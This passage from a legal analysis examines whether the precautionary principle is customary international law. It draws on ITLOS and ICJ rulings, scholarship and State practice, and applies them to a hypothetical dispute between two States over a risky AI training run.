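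Wollensak's *The Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention* quotes a separate opinion by Judge Tullio Treves that raises a more basic difficulty. Treves thought that a precautionary approach seemed inherent in the notion of provisional measures. If so, the order gives little support to paragraph 131, because a court that grants provisional measures always acts before it has settled the facts, and its caution in doing so is weak evidence of what States must do in ordinary times. Treves later presided over the Seabed Chamber in 2011 and evidently did not see this as an obstacle. No tribunal tested the point in a full hearing, because the arbitrators decided that they lacked jurisdiction.

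ITLOS used the phrase "prudence and caution" again in *MOX Plant* (2001), Ireland's case against the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. This time it required the two states only to cooperate. Wollensak notes that ITLOS called cooperation a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, but the tribunal did not stop the plant. Wolfrum wrote separately that it was "still a matter of discussion" whether precaution had become custom. Ten years later he joined the unanimous opinion that found a trend towards custom.

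So the same words led to a catch limit in one case and talks in the other. Even if State A persuaded a tribunal that State B had to be cautious, it might get only an order to consult. That order could still be useful, because Treves suggested in *MOX Plant* that duties such as cooperation may be relevant to due diligence. If so, State B might fail to exercise due diligence simply by refusing to discuss the risks of the training run.

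### Does due diligence make the trend unnecessary?

A sponsoring State must act on plausible indications of risk because its duty of due diligence requires it, whether or not the precautionary principle is also customary law.

State A would want to apply the same argument outside seabed mining, through the customary duty of prevention. If the due diligence required by that duty includes precaution, State A does not have to prove a separate precautionary rule. State B would also find it harder to claim an exemption as a persistent objector. It may have denied for decades that precaution is custom, but it would presumably need to have objected to the duty of prevention itself.

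Under the seabed regime, a sponsoring State owes compensation only if its failure has led to damage. But the judges added that a failure without material damage still has consequences under customary law, which does not make damage a condition of responsibility. State A could therefore complain about a lack of diligence before any catastrophe happened, which matters because a right to complain afterwards might be worth very little.

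An independent customary rule would still have some advantage because, unlike due diligence, it would not need to attach to another duty. But a rule worded like Principle 15 would be limited to the environment.

A separate obligation may also be stricter. In the seabed regime, a State is not liable for damage its contractor causes if the State has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to make the contractor comply. The judges held that this exemption does not cover the State's direct obligations, which include applying precaution under the regulations. The difference may be small in practice, because a State that has taken all those measures has probably been cautious as well.

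### How far an opinion about the seabed reaches

French welcomed the opinion but warned against extrapolating too broadly from the deep seabed regime, which he called *sui generis*, or one of a kind. The warning applies with some force to paragraph 131. Sponsoring States have joined the convention, chosen to support a particular company, and accepted an international authority that writes binding rules for a shared resource. Those rules already contained precaution, which is partly why French thought it reasonable to read precaution into due diligence. None of these conditions holds for a government that merely has an AI company on its territory.

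Judge Elsa Kelly of ITLOS, in an essay in the same volume as Golitsyn's speech, wrote that the effect of paragraph 131 was to refer the question of precaution back to the provisions of the convention. This supports the objection because, on her reading, the judges were interpreting a treaty and said nothing about what due diligence means elsewhere.

State A can fairly reply that the judges based their idea of due diligence partly on sources outside seabed law. They drew on the 2010 river judgment of the International Court of Justice and on the International Law Commission's articles about hazardous activities that cause harm across borders. If the concept is the same, it is hard to see why a diligent State should have to heed uncertain risks from activities on the ocean floor but not from a mill on a border river.

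The passages the judges quoted from the two sources to define due diligence do not mention precaution. The judges added it themselves, with only the tuna order as support. The part of the opinion that State A most needs therefore had the least authority behind it in 2011, although the International Court of Justice has since adopted paragraph 131.

Some sympathetic readers made the opinion sound more general than it was. Anton, Makgill and Payne, who had been counsel for the International Union for Conservation of Nature in the proceedings, wrote in *Seabed Mining* (2011) that "States" must apply a precautionary approach as part of due diligence. They were discussing sponsoring States and may only have been abbreviating, but paragraph 131 of the opinion refers to sponsoring States throughout, and omitting "sponsoring" makes the duty read like general law.

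The judges said that each party to the convention "may" be entitled to claim compensation for harm to the high seas or the deep seabed, because States owe everyone a duty to protect those areas. Anton and colleagues pointed out that "may" could be read as merely hypothetical. In any case, State A could rely on the passage only if a data centre in State B threatened one of those areas.

Kelly made the strongest claim about custom, writing in ITLOS's volume that there was "a fair amount of agreement" that Principle 15 had become a customary rule, and that the 2011 opinion had considerably strengthened its status. Her reasons are not fully convincing. She cited the practice of a considerable number of States, but attributed the *opinio juris* to "many authors and international institutions", when the test is what States themselves accept as law. She also conceded that the principle is not interpreted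 or applied uniformly, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of consistent practice.

Kelly's reading of the principle's content would be even worse for State A. She thought that Principle 15 allows States to act under scientific uncertainty but does not require them to. If this rule has become custom, State B does not break it by allowing the training run.

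## The International Court of Justice: from Pulp Mills to the 2025 climate opinion

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, and other tribunals tend to look to it before they declare a new rule of custom, as the WTO's judges did in 1998. For years the Court said little about precaution. In its climate opinion of 23 July 2025, it made precaution part of a duty that binds every State, but it did not say whether precaution is itself a rule of custom.

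### Three cases in which precaution achieved little

In 1995 France announced that it would resume nuclear tests beneath two atolls in the South Pacific. New Zealand asked the Court to reopen a case it had brought in 1973 against French tests in the atmosphere. It argued, among other things, that precaution put the burden on France to prove in advance that the tests would not contaminate the sea. The Court refused by twelve votes to three, without ruling on the precaution argument, because the old case concerned atmospheric tests and the new tests were underground.

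Two of the dissenting judges did reach it, though both hedged. Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka thought that precaution was gaining support as part of international environmental law. He saw it as an answer to a problem of evidence, since the State that creates a danger often holds most of the information about it. Sir Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand and its appointee to the bench for the case, wrote that precaution might by then be a principle of customary law. Weeramantry's point about information applies well to AI, because State B and its company will know far more about the training run than State A does.

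Hungary relied on scientific uncertainty in a different way in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). It had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, but stopped work in 1989 because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and the river's ecology. It later pleaded "ecological necessity". A State may plead necessity to excuse a breach of its obligations if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The Court accepted that the environment could be such an interest, and that even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to occur. But Hungary had to establish that the peril existed, and fearing a possible one was not enough. The Court found that the dangers Hungary described were uncertain, and that uncertainty alone, however serious, could not establish a peril.

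If State A could not show that State B had breached an obligation, it might still withhold what it owes under the trade agreement and plead necessity. Under the Court's reasoning in this ruling, it would then have to establish the peril of an AI catastrophe, and a danger whose probability nobody can establish would probably not qualify.

The ICJ ruled on the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Uruguay had authorised a large pulp mill on the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina complained that the mill polluted the river in breach of a 1975 treaty between the two countries. It also argued that the treaty's precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, so that Uruguay had to show that the mill was safe. Uruguay replied that a treaty would have to reverse the burden explicitly.

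In paragraph 164 the Court accepted that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting and applying the treaty, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina still had to prove the facts it relied on, though the Court expected Uruguay to co-operate by producing any evidence it had.

Placing the burden of proof on Argentina mattered. Argentina pointed to an algal bloom on 4 February 2009 and to toxins that it said had deformed rotifers, which are microscopic river animals. The Court was not satisfied that the mill had caused the bloom. It found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, such as the duty to inform the joint river commission, but not its duty to prevent pollution. If Uruguay had needed to prove that the mill was harmless, it might well have lost on the bloom.

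Some judges wanted a more ambitious judgment. In his separate opinion, Judge Cançado Trindade wrote that he was more inclined to dwell on legal principles "than on chemical substances", and he regretted that the Court had not affirmed precaution as one of them. Scholars have continued to discuss reversing the burden of proof. Monika Ambrus noted in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* (2012) that one interpretation of precaution between States involves this shift. But a State suing another before the Court would have to persuade the judges to depart from *Pulp Mills* or base its case on something easier to prove.

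### ITLOS in 2024: States "must" apply precaution

A commission of small island States asked ITLOS what the law of the sea convention requires States to do about climate change. ITLOS (2024) answered that States must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and that "scientific certainty is not required". Where certainty is lacking, they "must apply the precautionary approach".

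The convention does not explicitly mention precaution, but ITLOS found it implicit in the convention's idea of pollution, which covers potential as well as actual harmful effects. In paragraph 242, the tribunal added due diligence as a second basis. States fall short of the required diligence if they disregard or do not "adequately account for" the risks of activities under their jurisdiction or control, even if the evidence about the probability and severity of the harm is insufficient.

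In some respects ITLOS went further than its own Seabed Chamber had in 2011. The Chamber had written about the due diligence "of sponsoring States". ITLOS quoted the same sentence without those words and applied it to every party to the convention. It also said a State could breach the duty by taking a risk too lightly, whereas the Chamber had mentioned only disregarding the risk. ITLOS did not repeat the requirement of "plausible indications", perhaps because the evidence on climate change was strong enough to meet any threshold.

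ITLOS was more cautious about custom. It recalled the trend the Chamber had seen in 2011 but did not say how far it had gone in the following thirteen years. The obligation expressed by "must" therefore rests on a treaty about the sea. The United States, where several leading AI companies are based, is not a party to it.

### Precaution among the Court's guiding principles

The General Assembly asked the Court what obligations States have "under international law", and the Court took this to mean all of international law. In its climate opinion, the Court placed precaution among the "guiding principles", separate from the binding rules.

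The Court's reasons were brief. Many participants had addressed whether States must exercise precaution in their climate policies. The Court replied in paragraph 158 by quoting Principle 15 and noting that States should take the same kind of measures under the climate treaties. In paragraph 161 it listed precaution with four other guiding principles. It later wrote that these principles are not "standalone obligations" within the framework of the climate treaties, but this statement does not address customary law.

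The Court's treatment of other norms gives a better idea of what it was prepared to say.

| Norm | Status in the climate opinion | Paragraphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing significant environmental harm | Customary duty, which extends to the climate system | 132–139 |
| Co-operating to protect the environment | Customary duty and also a guiding principle | 140–142 |
| Sustainable development | Guiding principle with "uncontested universal recognition" | 147 |
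| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Guiding principle that creates no new obligations | 151 |
| Precaution | Guiding principle, and part of due diligence | 158, 161, 294 |
| "Polluter pays" | Not part of the applicable law | 160 |

Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", States that have contributed more to a problem, and can do more about it, should bear more of the burden. The Court expressly said that this principle does not establish new obligations. It did not say the same about precaution, so State A could argue that whether precaution establishes new obligations is still an open question.

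The last row shows that guiding status matters. The Court left out "polluter pays" because the climate treaties do not contain it and States have not accepted that it applies directly between them without a treaty provision. State B could not dismiss precaution in the same way, because the Court considers it part of the law that a judge should use.

### What the silence about custom implies

The Court did not say whether precaution is custom. Calling it a guiding principle does not settle the question, since the duty to co-operate is both a guiding principle and custom. The Court also said that its list covered only the "most directly relevant" law, without prejudice to other rules. State A could argue that precaution is also custom and that the Court had no need to say so.

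State B has the stronger argument, because the Court's silence is harder to explain away than the WTO's. The General Assembly had asked the Court directly what States must do, and an independent customary duty of precaution would have been an obvious part of the answer.

The Court was also willing to find custom on fairly thin evidence. For the duty to co-operate, it treated a 1970 General Assembly declaration as a sign of *opinio juris*, cited treaties and two conference declarations, and referred to "the related practice of States" without describing any. Precaution has its own Rio principle and a comparable set of treaties, so the judges could have declared it custom by the same method.

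The judges may have avoided deciding whether precaution is custom so that they could remain unanimous. They all voted for the formal answer, and according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*, only four of the Court's 28 earlier advisory opinions had been unanimous. A sentence declaring precaution custom might have lost votes, and the Court did not need one once it had made precaution part of due diligence. The formal answer mentions States' differentiated responsibilities but not precaution, whereas the Seabed Chamber included precaution in its formal answer.

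The Court's silence is therefore fairly good evidence that it was not ready to recognise an independent rule in July 2025, but weaker evidence that no such rule exists.

### How "sponsoring States" became "a State"

Most of what State A can use is in paragraphs 293 and 294, where the Court discussed what due diligence requires. When reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm, States "are required" to take appropriate measures. When the science is uncertain, they "should" not hold back or delay for that reason. State B might rely on the weaker verb, but in the next paragraph the Court used the language of breach.

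There the Court agreed with paragraph 131 of the Seabed Chamber's opinion. Like ITLOS, it ended the quotation about due diligence just before "of sponsoring States". When it quoted the test of plausible indications, it replaced the Chamber's subject, "a sponsoring State", with its own words, "a State". It then attached this broader wording to the general duty to prevent significant harm to the environment.

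The quotation is accurate, but a test for States that sponsor seabed mining now applies to every State, and to any activity under its jurisdiction or control that might cause significant environmental harm.

The Court gave no reason for the extension except that it agreed with the conclusion. It did not discuss whether the seabed regime is a special case, as French had warned, and did not look for state practice. The step is defensible, since the Court regards due diligence as a standard that varies with circumstances. But the authority for it is weak, because the Chamber itself had relied only on the bluefin tuna order.

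The Court broadened its own precedent on precaution in its 2025 climate opinion. In Pulp Mills (2010), it had said that precaution may be relevant to one river treaty. Paragraph 180 of the climate opinion cites that passage for the "possible relevance" of precaution in international environmental law and in environmental treaties generally.

The Court left out the Chamber's sentence in paragraph 131 that a State which disregards the risks fails to comply with the precautionary approach. That sentence implied that a State could breach the precautionary approach itself. The Court kept only the point that disregarding the risks is a failure of due diligence. On the Court's wording, then, State A would have to plead a breach of the duty of prevention.

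The Court concluded that precaution, "where applicable", guides States in determining the standard of conduct they must meet. It did not explain the qualification. The phrase could mean that precaution applies only to the serious or irreversible damage that Principle 15 mentions. It could also mean "where the science is uncertain". That reading would fit paragraph 136, which lists "if necessary, precautionary measures" among the elements of diligence.

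Jutta Brunnée, dean of law at the University of Toronto, appears to prefer the narrower reading. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), she linked the test of plausible indications to threats of serious or irreversible harm. That reading would answer French's complaint about the Chamber's test.

### Does an uncertain risk trigger the duty at all?

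The duty of prevention arises only where there is a risk of significant harm. Following ITLOS, the Court explained in paragraph 275 that risk depends on the "probability or foreseeability" of the harm together with its "severity or magnitude". A State has to do more as the harm becomes more probable and serious.

The Court gave no formula for combining the probability of harm with its severity. The simplest formula would multiply them. Suppose one factory has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 tonnes of fish, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 tonnes. The expected loss is 10 tonnes in both cases, so both would call for the same care. By the same method, even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would be an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and State B would have to take it very seriously. However, a court might instead treat a very remote possibility as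 no risk at all.

Multiplication also requires a probability, and nobody has one for an AI catastrophe. The word "foreseeability" helps State A because people can foresee a kind of accident without being able to estimate its probability.

State B could raise a more technical defence, because the Court treated risk as the condition for the duty to exist and precaution as only one element of the diligence that the duty then requires. State B would argue that State A has not established a risk, so no duty has arisen and precaution does not apply.

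State A can answer that if States had to act only on established risks, they would never need to consider "plausible indications of potential risks". Paragraph 283 also requires States to seek the information they need to assess how probable and serious the harm is. That duty would make little sense if it arose only after someone else had completed the assessment. State A's reading seems better, but the Court did not have to choose, because it regarded the climate risk as beyond dispute.

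### The duty to find out

Paragraph 283 may be more useful to State A than anything the Court wrote explicitly about precaution. Due diligence requires States to "actively pursue" the relevant scientific information, so a government cannot avoid its duty by remaining uninformed. The Court made an allowance for States that lack the capacity to obtain the information or act on it, but a State with a leading AI industry could hardly claim that allowance.

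Other parts of the climate opinion support the same conclusion. The Court described environmental impact assessment as an expression of "a more general rule" that States must assess risks to the environment. Where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm, a State may also have to notify and consult others about how to prevent the harm. In paragraph 300 the Court added that the existence of a risk, and what diligence requires in response, "should be determined objectively", so State B's own confidence in the training run would not settle either question.

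The Court did not revisit its decision in *Pulp Mills*, and the burden of proof stays with State A. But State A could try to show that there were plausible indications of danger and that State B never investigated them, without having to show that the training run will probably end in catastrophe. If State B had commissioned no assessment, State A might be able to prove that from public records, but if State B had commissioned one and kept it secret, State A would again face the problem Weeramantry identified, that the other state holds the evidence.

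The Court did place a burden on States outside the climate treaties that do not co-operate in an equivalent way. They have to demonstrate that their policies conform to custom, whereas outsiders that do co-operate in that way may satisfy it. The Court considered that a State which fully complies with the treaties in good faith probably meets most of its customary duties too. It did not base the burden on precaution. It could compare outsiders with the members of a climate convention that has 198 parties, and no AI treaty offers a similar benchmark.

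State B could not avoid responsibility just because a private company is doing the training. In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (2025), Caroline Foster, a law professor in Auckland, calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion. The Court wrote that a State may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private emissions. State A would argue that the same is true of other private activities that threaten significant environmental harm.

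### Precaution had little to do

The Court called the character of the climate risk "indisputably established". It relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and found that accumulated greenhouse gases are already causing significant harm. A government does not need the precautionary principle to justify acting on such evidence.

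The main practical result of the climate opinion is that States owe "stringent" due diligence on climate change, with heightened vigilance. The Court derived this from how much scientists know and how serious the threat is. It wrote in paragraph 283 that the standard becomes more demanding for all States where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. State A therefore cannot simply assume that the "stringent" standard applies to AI. It could rely on the severity of an AI catastrophe, but it has no equivalent of the IPCC's findings on probability.

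ITLOS, in a similar position, had called precaution "all the more necessary" because of the serious and irreversible damage that the best available science had identified. That is a slightly odd argument for a principle designed for cases where the science is incomplete, and it suggests that the judges were using precaution to reinforce a conclusion they had already reached.

Neither court has shown how precaution works when the evidence is really in doubt. The Court would probably have given the General Assembly the same answers without paragraphs 293 and 294 of the 2025 opinion. They state the law in general terms and deserve weight, but the Court has not yet applied them to a case where the parties disagree about whether the danger exists.

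### Judges and scholars who wanted more, or less

Twelve separate opinions accompany the climate opinion. Some of the judges' best-known complaints have little to do with precaution. Foster reported that Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted the Court to be more emphatic about fossil fuel production. Judge Yusuf objected to how the Court interpreted the General Assembly's questions, a criticism Papadaki (2026) discussed with some sympathy.

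Brunnée welcomed the opinion and highlighted two findings that would help State A. The first was that a State can breach the duty of prevention without causing harm, and other States can then demand that it stop. In some earlier judgments the Court had seemed to suggest that a State did not breach the substantive duty until damage occurred, a rule that would be useless against a catastrophe. The second was that States owe their climate obligations to all other States, so any State may complain of a breach. Brunnée thought the same should be true of all obligations to prevent environmental harm. A right to complain does not automatically include a right to take countermeasures, and lawyers disagree about whether an uninjured State may take them.

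James Harrison of the University of Edinburgh was more critical of the method. In *The International Court of Justice's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, he observed that the Court had extended the customary duty of prevention to the climate without trying to establish state practice or *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission had been more careful in 2021, regarding the duty as firmly established for cross-border air pollution but "still somewhat unsettled" for damage to the global atmosphere.

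Harrison's criticism could help either side. State A might hope that the Court would extend the duty to a new global danger just as readily, assuming that the duty can cover harm from AI at all. But Harrison also thought that a proper search might have supported the Court, because nearly every state has joined the climate convention and its parties have adopted decisions by consensus. If a court required such a search for AI, State A would have much less evidence to offer.

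Other courts have used similar language. In *Climate change AO comparative table* (2025), Rashmi Raman of the National University of Singapore lists references to due diligence and precaution among the points shared by the advisory opinions of ITLOS, the Court and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. A fourth request for an advisory opinion was still pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

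Some governments wanted to limit the legal effect of the Court's opinion. When the General Assembly debated a resolution on climate obligations, Saudi Arabia argued that the Assembly could not use a non-binding opinion to create or expand legal duties, as reported in *United Nations passes strong climate resolution*. The United States rejected giving the opinion "legal or operational weight".

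## Scholars and States divided: does the evidence add up to custom?

Scholars had been arguing over the status of precaution for about thirty years when the International Court of Justice left the question open in 2025. Pedersen (2014), in *From Abundance to Indeterminacy*, divided them into a "custom camp" and a "no-custom camp". He accused the custom camp of "precaution spotting", roughly treating every mention of precaution as evidence of law, and the no-custom camp of ignoring the difference between precise rules and flexible standards.

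Both camps rely on much the same treaties, statutes and judgments, so they mostly disagree about what these prove. State A needs them to prove both general practice and *opinio juris*.

### The case for custom

In *The precautionary principle as a norm of customary international law*, McIntyre and Mosedale (1997) argued only five years after the Rio Declaration that precaution had already crystallised into custom. Philippe Sands and Jacqueline Peel, who wrote a standard textbook on international environmental law, are more careful. They think there is enough state practice for a strong argument that Principle 15 reflects custom, but they leave open what follows from it in a particular case, which State A would need to know.

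A few judges have agreed that precaution is customary law. In 2006, Raúl Vinuesa, whom Argentina appointed to the bench for *Pulp Mills*, called it "a rule of law within general international law as it stands today". He was the only judge to vote for Argentina's request for interim orders. Judge Cançado Trindade supports this view only in part, because he relied mainly on general principles of law.

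The Dutch lawyer Arie Trouwborst has done the most to say what the customary rule would contain. Trouwborst (2006), in *Precautionary rights and duties of states*, took it as established that precaution is custom and asked what that means. His answer has two parts:

- If there are reasonable grounds for concern that *significant* environmental harm may occur, a State has a right to take effective and proportionate action.
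- If the feared harm is *serious or irreversible*, the State has a duty to take such action.

The right and the duty remain even when the cause, extent or probability of the harm is uncertain. This helps State A, because it covers a danger whose probability nobody can establish. But Trouwborst excluded purely hypothetical scenarios. He also concluded that precaution lowers the standard of proof without automatically shifting the burden of proof to whoever carries out the activity. The Court took the same view of the burden in *Pulp Mills* four years later.

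Trouwborst infers the duty largely from the wording of the texts. In his chapter *Third Leg of the Tripod*, he reports that they almost always use words such as "shall", "must" or "should". Of the legal instruments in his earlier survey, only Article 5.7 of the WTO's health agreement used permissive language. This is weaker evidence of a duty than it seems, because mandatory wording can also protect a country's freedom to act. Under the Cartagena Protocol, scientific uncertainty "shall not prevent" an importing country from taking a decision on a genetically modified organism, but that clause doesn't require any country to ban anything.

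The texts come from many parts of the world, which helps show that the practice is widespread. Wollensak lists treaties on hazardous waste in Africa, pollution in the Baltic and the North-East Atlantic, Pacific fisheries and Lake Tanganyika. Trouwborst adds domestic laws, including a French statute of 1995 and New Zealand's Fisheries Act of 1996.

He also mentions a 2003 dispute in which Malaysia challenged Singapore's land reclamation. Lawyers for both countries accepted that precaution may require a government to act before any harm is apparent. Singapore's concession is better evidence of *opinio juris* than most of the evidence cited for custom, because Singapore was the country reclaiming the land.

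Trouwborst concedes that the duty is fairly new. He writes that governments have long been cautious, but "only of late" out of a sense of duty. If so, the older practice shows prudence, and the case for a duty depends on evidence from the years since precaution entered international texts.

### Two national judgments and a circle of citations

National judgments can help to prove custom, since the International Law Commission counts them both as state practice and as possible evidence of *opinio juris*. Those who argue that the precautionary principle is custom rely especially on one Indian case and one Canadian case.

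In *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v. Union of India* (1996), the Supreme Court of India dealt with tanneries in Tamil Nadu that were discharging untreated effluent. It held that precaution was part of Indian environmental law, and that a developer must show that its activity is environmentally benign. This is the strong version of precaution that State A would like. But the judges relied mainly on India's constitution and environmental statutes, and did not survey what other States do. They added that once precaution was accepted as custom, Indian law could easily absorb it.

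In the Canadian case, *Spraytech* (2001), two landscaping companies challenged a by-law restricting pesticide use in the town of Hudson, Quebec. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the by-law. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, writing for four of the seven judges, wrote that it was consistent with precaution, and that there might be enough state practice for "a good argument" that precaution is custom. The other three judges thought the international sources had little relevance.

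L'Heureux-Dubé supported her remark by citing the Indian judgments and scholars including McIntyre and Mosedale. A scholar who now cites *Spraytech* as evidence of custom is therefore partly citing McIntyre and Mosedale again. The weakness of precaution spotting is that a long list of authorities may contain only a few independent ones.

Canada's practice is also inconsistent. Its government had told the WTO's judges in *EC–Hormones* that precaution was not yet part of international law, and the International Law Commission says a State's practice may be given less weight when it varies. More importantly, both courts were deciding what public authorities could or must do at home, and neither held that India or Canada owed precaution to another country.

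International courts and tribunals outside the main line of cases have added little to the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution in *Tătar v. Romania* in 2009, but Pedersen notes that it then failed to build on the argument. In 2013, arbitrators in a dispute between Pakistan and India over a hydroelectric project declined to adopt a precautionary approach because they did not want to act as policymakers.

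### Do the texts state one rule?

Those who doubt that precaution is custom include Daniel Bodansky, Alan Boyle and Catherine Redgwell, and James Crawford, who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice. One of their main objections is that the texts differ too much to support a single rule.

| Text | What triggers it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | An activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature, with effects that nobody fully understands | The activity should not proceed |
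| North Sea conference in The Hague, 1990 | Potentially damaging substances that are toxic, persistent and liable to build up in living things | Governments act even with no scientific evidence of a causal link |
| Bergen Declaration, 1990 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone measures |
| Rio Principle 15, 1992 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty shall not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
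| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Potential adverse effects of a genetically modified organism | The importing country may restrict it despite the uncertainty |

State B would probably have to stop the training run if the World Charter's version of precaution were custom, but could let it continue if the Cartagena version were. So even if precaution is custom, State A cannot know whether it can demand a stop without knowing which version applies.

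*The Precautionary Principle in the SPS Agreement* (Amador Hasbun, 2009) points out that although the Bergen and Rio texts share the same trigger, only Rio limits the measures to cost-effective ones. Amador Hasbun concludes from this that there is no generally recognised definition. In his view, a customary principle needs a harmonious definition and consistent application.

Those who consider the principle custom can answer that the texts share a core. Wollensak accepts that no universal definition exists, but finds three elements in many of the texts: a threat of environmental harm, scientific uncertainty, and action despite the uncertainty. He takes these elements from an article by Trouwborst, so this is not independent support. The texts do seem to share this core, but it leaves out how much evidence of a threat is needed and how much action a government must take, and State A and State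 B would disagree about both.

Bodansky also objects to the negative wording of Principle 15. It bars governments only from using lack of certainty as a reason to postpone measures, so they may still postpone them for other reasons, such as cost. State B could justify allowing the training run by its economic benefits and never mention the science.

Trouwborst replies that a ban on delaying protective measures assumes that the measures are due. Some later texts expressly cover inaction as well as delay. The 2001 South-East Atlantic fisheries convention, for example, rules out uncertainty as a reason for "postponing or failing to take" conservation measures. This answers the suggestion that a State may do nothing because the science is incomplete, but it does not really answer Bodansky, because the convention, too, excludes only one reason for inaction.

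### The North Sea test

In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, the International Court of Justice explained when a treaty provision can become custom. The cases concerned West Germany's seabed boundaries with Denmark and the Netherlands. Both neighbours wanted lines equidistant from the coasts, the method in a 1958 convention that West Germany had not ratified. They argued that the method had become custom and therefore bound West Germany anyway.

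The Court disagreed. It said that a provision must have "a fundamentally norm-creating character" to form the basis of a general rule of law. It doubted that equidistance qualified, because the convention put it second to agreement between the countries, made an exception for "special circumstances" whose meaning was controversial, and let parties opt out through reservations.

Precaution does better than equidistance on two of these points. Principle 15 does not make precaution secondary to another method, and neither the climate convention nor the Cartagena Protocol allows reservations. The remaining point is a problem because "cost-effective" and "according to their capabilities" are open-ended in much the same way as "special circumstances", and governments still disagree about what precaution means.

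Vagueness alone cannot keep precaution from being custom, because due diligence is also vague and the Court applies it as part of custom. Pedersen makes this point by distinguishing a rule, such as "drive at no more than 50 km/h", from a standard, such as "drive carefully", since a court can enforce either. The no-excuse version of precaution is probably definite enough to be a legal norm, but there is much less agreement on the stronger versions.

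The 1969 judgment also requires evidence that States follow the norm, which is harder for State A to provide. Practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and include the States whose interests the norm specially affects. The Court gave little weight to the use of equidistance by States that were, or would soon become, parties to the 1958 convention, since they were presumably just applying the convention.

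Much of the practice on precaution has the same defect. The problem is worse when nearly every country has joined a treaty, because few countries are left outside it whose behaviour could provide evidence of a separate customary rule. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, after the American judge Richard Baxter.

However, the Court has not applied its own test strictly to environmental law. In 2010 it accepted that general international law requires environmental impact assessment, after very little discussion of practice. The United States complained about this in the climate proceedings, noting that much of the practice came from treaties. The Court thus recognised a duty closely related to precaution even though the same objection could be made to it. Pedersen suggests, in what he calls a perhaps cynical explanation, that lawyers treat impact assessment and the duty to prevent harm differently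 from precaution because the Court has confirmed those two duties but has so far not confirmed precaution.

Behind this is a disagreement about method, since some scholars look for custom in what States do and others in what they declare. Bodansky thinks that much of customary environmental law rests on declarations, and warned that a government lawyer who used it to predict how States will behave would be committing "malpractice". Pedersen accepts that there are several ways of identifying custom. State A has a far better case if custom can rest on declarations, because governments endorse precaution in writing much more often than anyone can show them acting on it from a sense of obligation.

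### What governments have said

Nearly a hundred States and organisations filed written statements in the climate proceedings of 2023 to 2025. The United States argued for strict conditions, quoting the 1969 test for custom. It accepted that the Court had identified a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders, but argued that the duty arises only when a State is generally aware of the harm or risk. In its view, theoretical writings by scientists are not enough, and if no harm has yet occurred, someone has to assess its likelihood and size, including in numbers.

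These arguments concerned prevention, not the status of precaution, but accepting them would leave precaution with very little effect. If the United States is right that a risk must be quantified before the duty arises, State B owes no one a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, because nobody can reliably quantify the risk.

Kuwait told the Court that the precautionary clause of the climate convention is an exhortation rather than an obligation, because it uses "should". The United States took the same view of "should" in the climate treaties generally. If they are right, Trouwborst counts some texts as compulsory that are not.

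The small island States wanted the Court to go well beyond the climate treaties. Solomon Islands argued that it should read those treaties in the light of customary rules and general principles. Vanuatu maintained that a duty of due diligence to prevent foreseeable harm had existed since at least the end of the nineteenth century. Barbados pointed to scientists who had worked on carbon dioxide and warming in the 1890s and 1930s. The arguments of Vanuatu and Barbados do not depend on precaution being custom, since a State that knew of a danger cannot plead uncertainty about it. State A cannot make the same argument about AI, at least until the evidence is much better.

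The European Union has the most consistent record of support. Its founding treaty has based environmental policy on precaution since the 1990s, and the Union argued at the WTO that precaution is a customary rule. Yet Pedersen notes that individual member States have argued against customary status. When the General Assembly debated its request for the climate opinion in March 2023, the Union said it expected the Court to answer on the basis of current international law, so it was not asking the judges to create new duties.

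Governments also tend to treat precaution as binding when it serves their interests. Argentina challenged Europe's precautionary approach to genetically modified crops at the WTO, then relied on precaution against Uruguay's pulp mill. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the second rested on a river treaty, but neither is much evidence of what Argentina believes custom requires of Argentina itself.

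A few objectors cannot stop a rule that everyone else accepts from becoming custom. State A's difficulty is that the objectors include the United States and Canada, which a rule about uncertain risks would specially affect because they have large biotechnology, farming and fossil fuel industries. Both have denied in litigation that precaution is custom. Even Trouwborst accepts the exception for persistent objectors, though the United States might have trouble using it because it has endorsed Principle 15 and joined the climate convention. The United States may object more to the name and status of precaution than to the idea that uncertainty is a poor excuse for inaction.

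### Between a rule and a mere policy

Several scholars side with neither camp. Boyle and Redgwell think precaution works better as a principle that courts and governments use when interpreting and applying other rules. This is close to what the Court later called a guiding principle.

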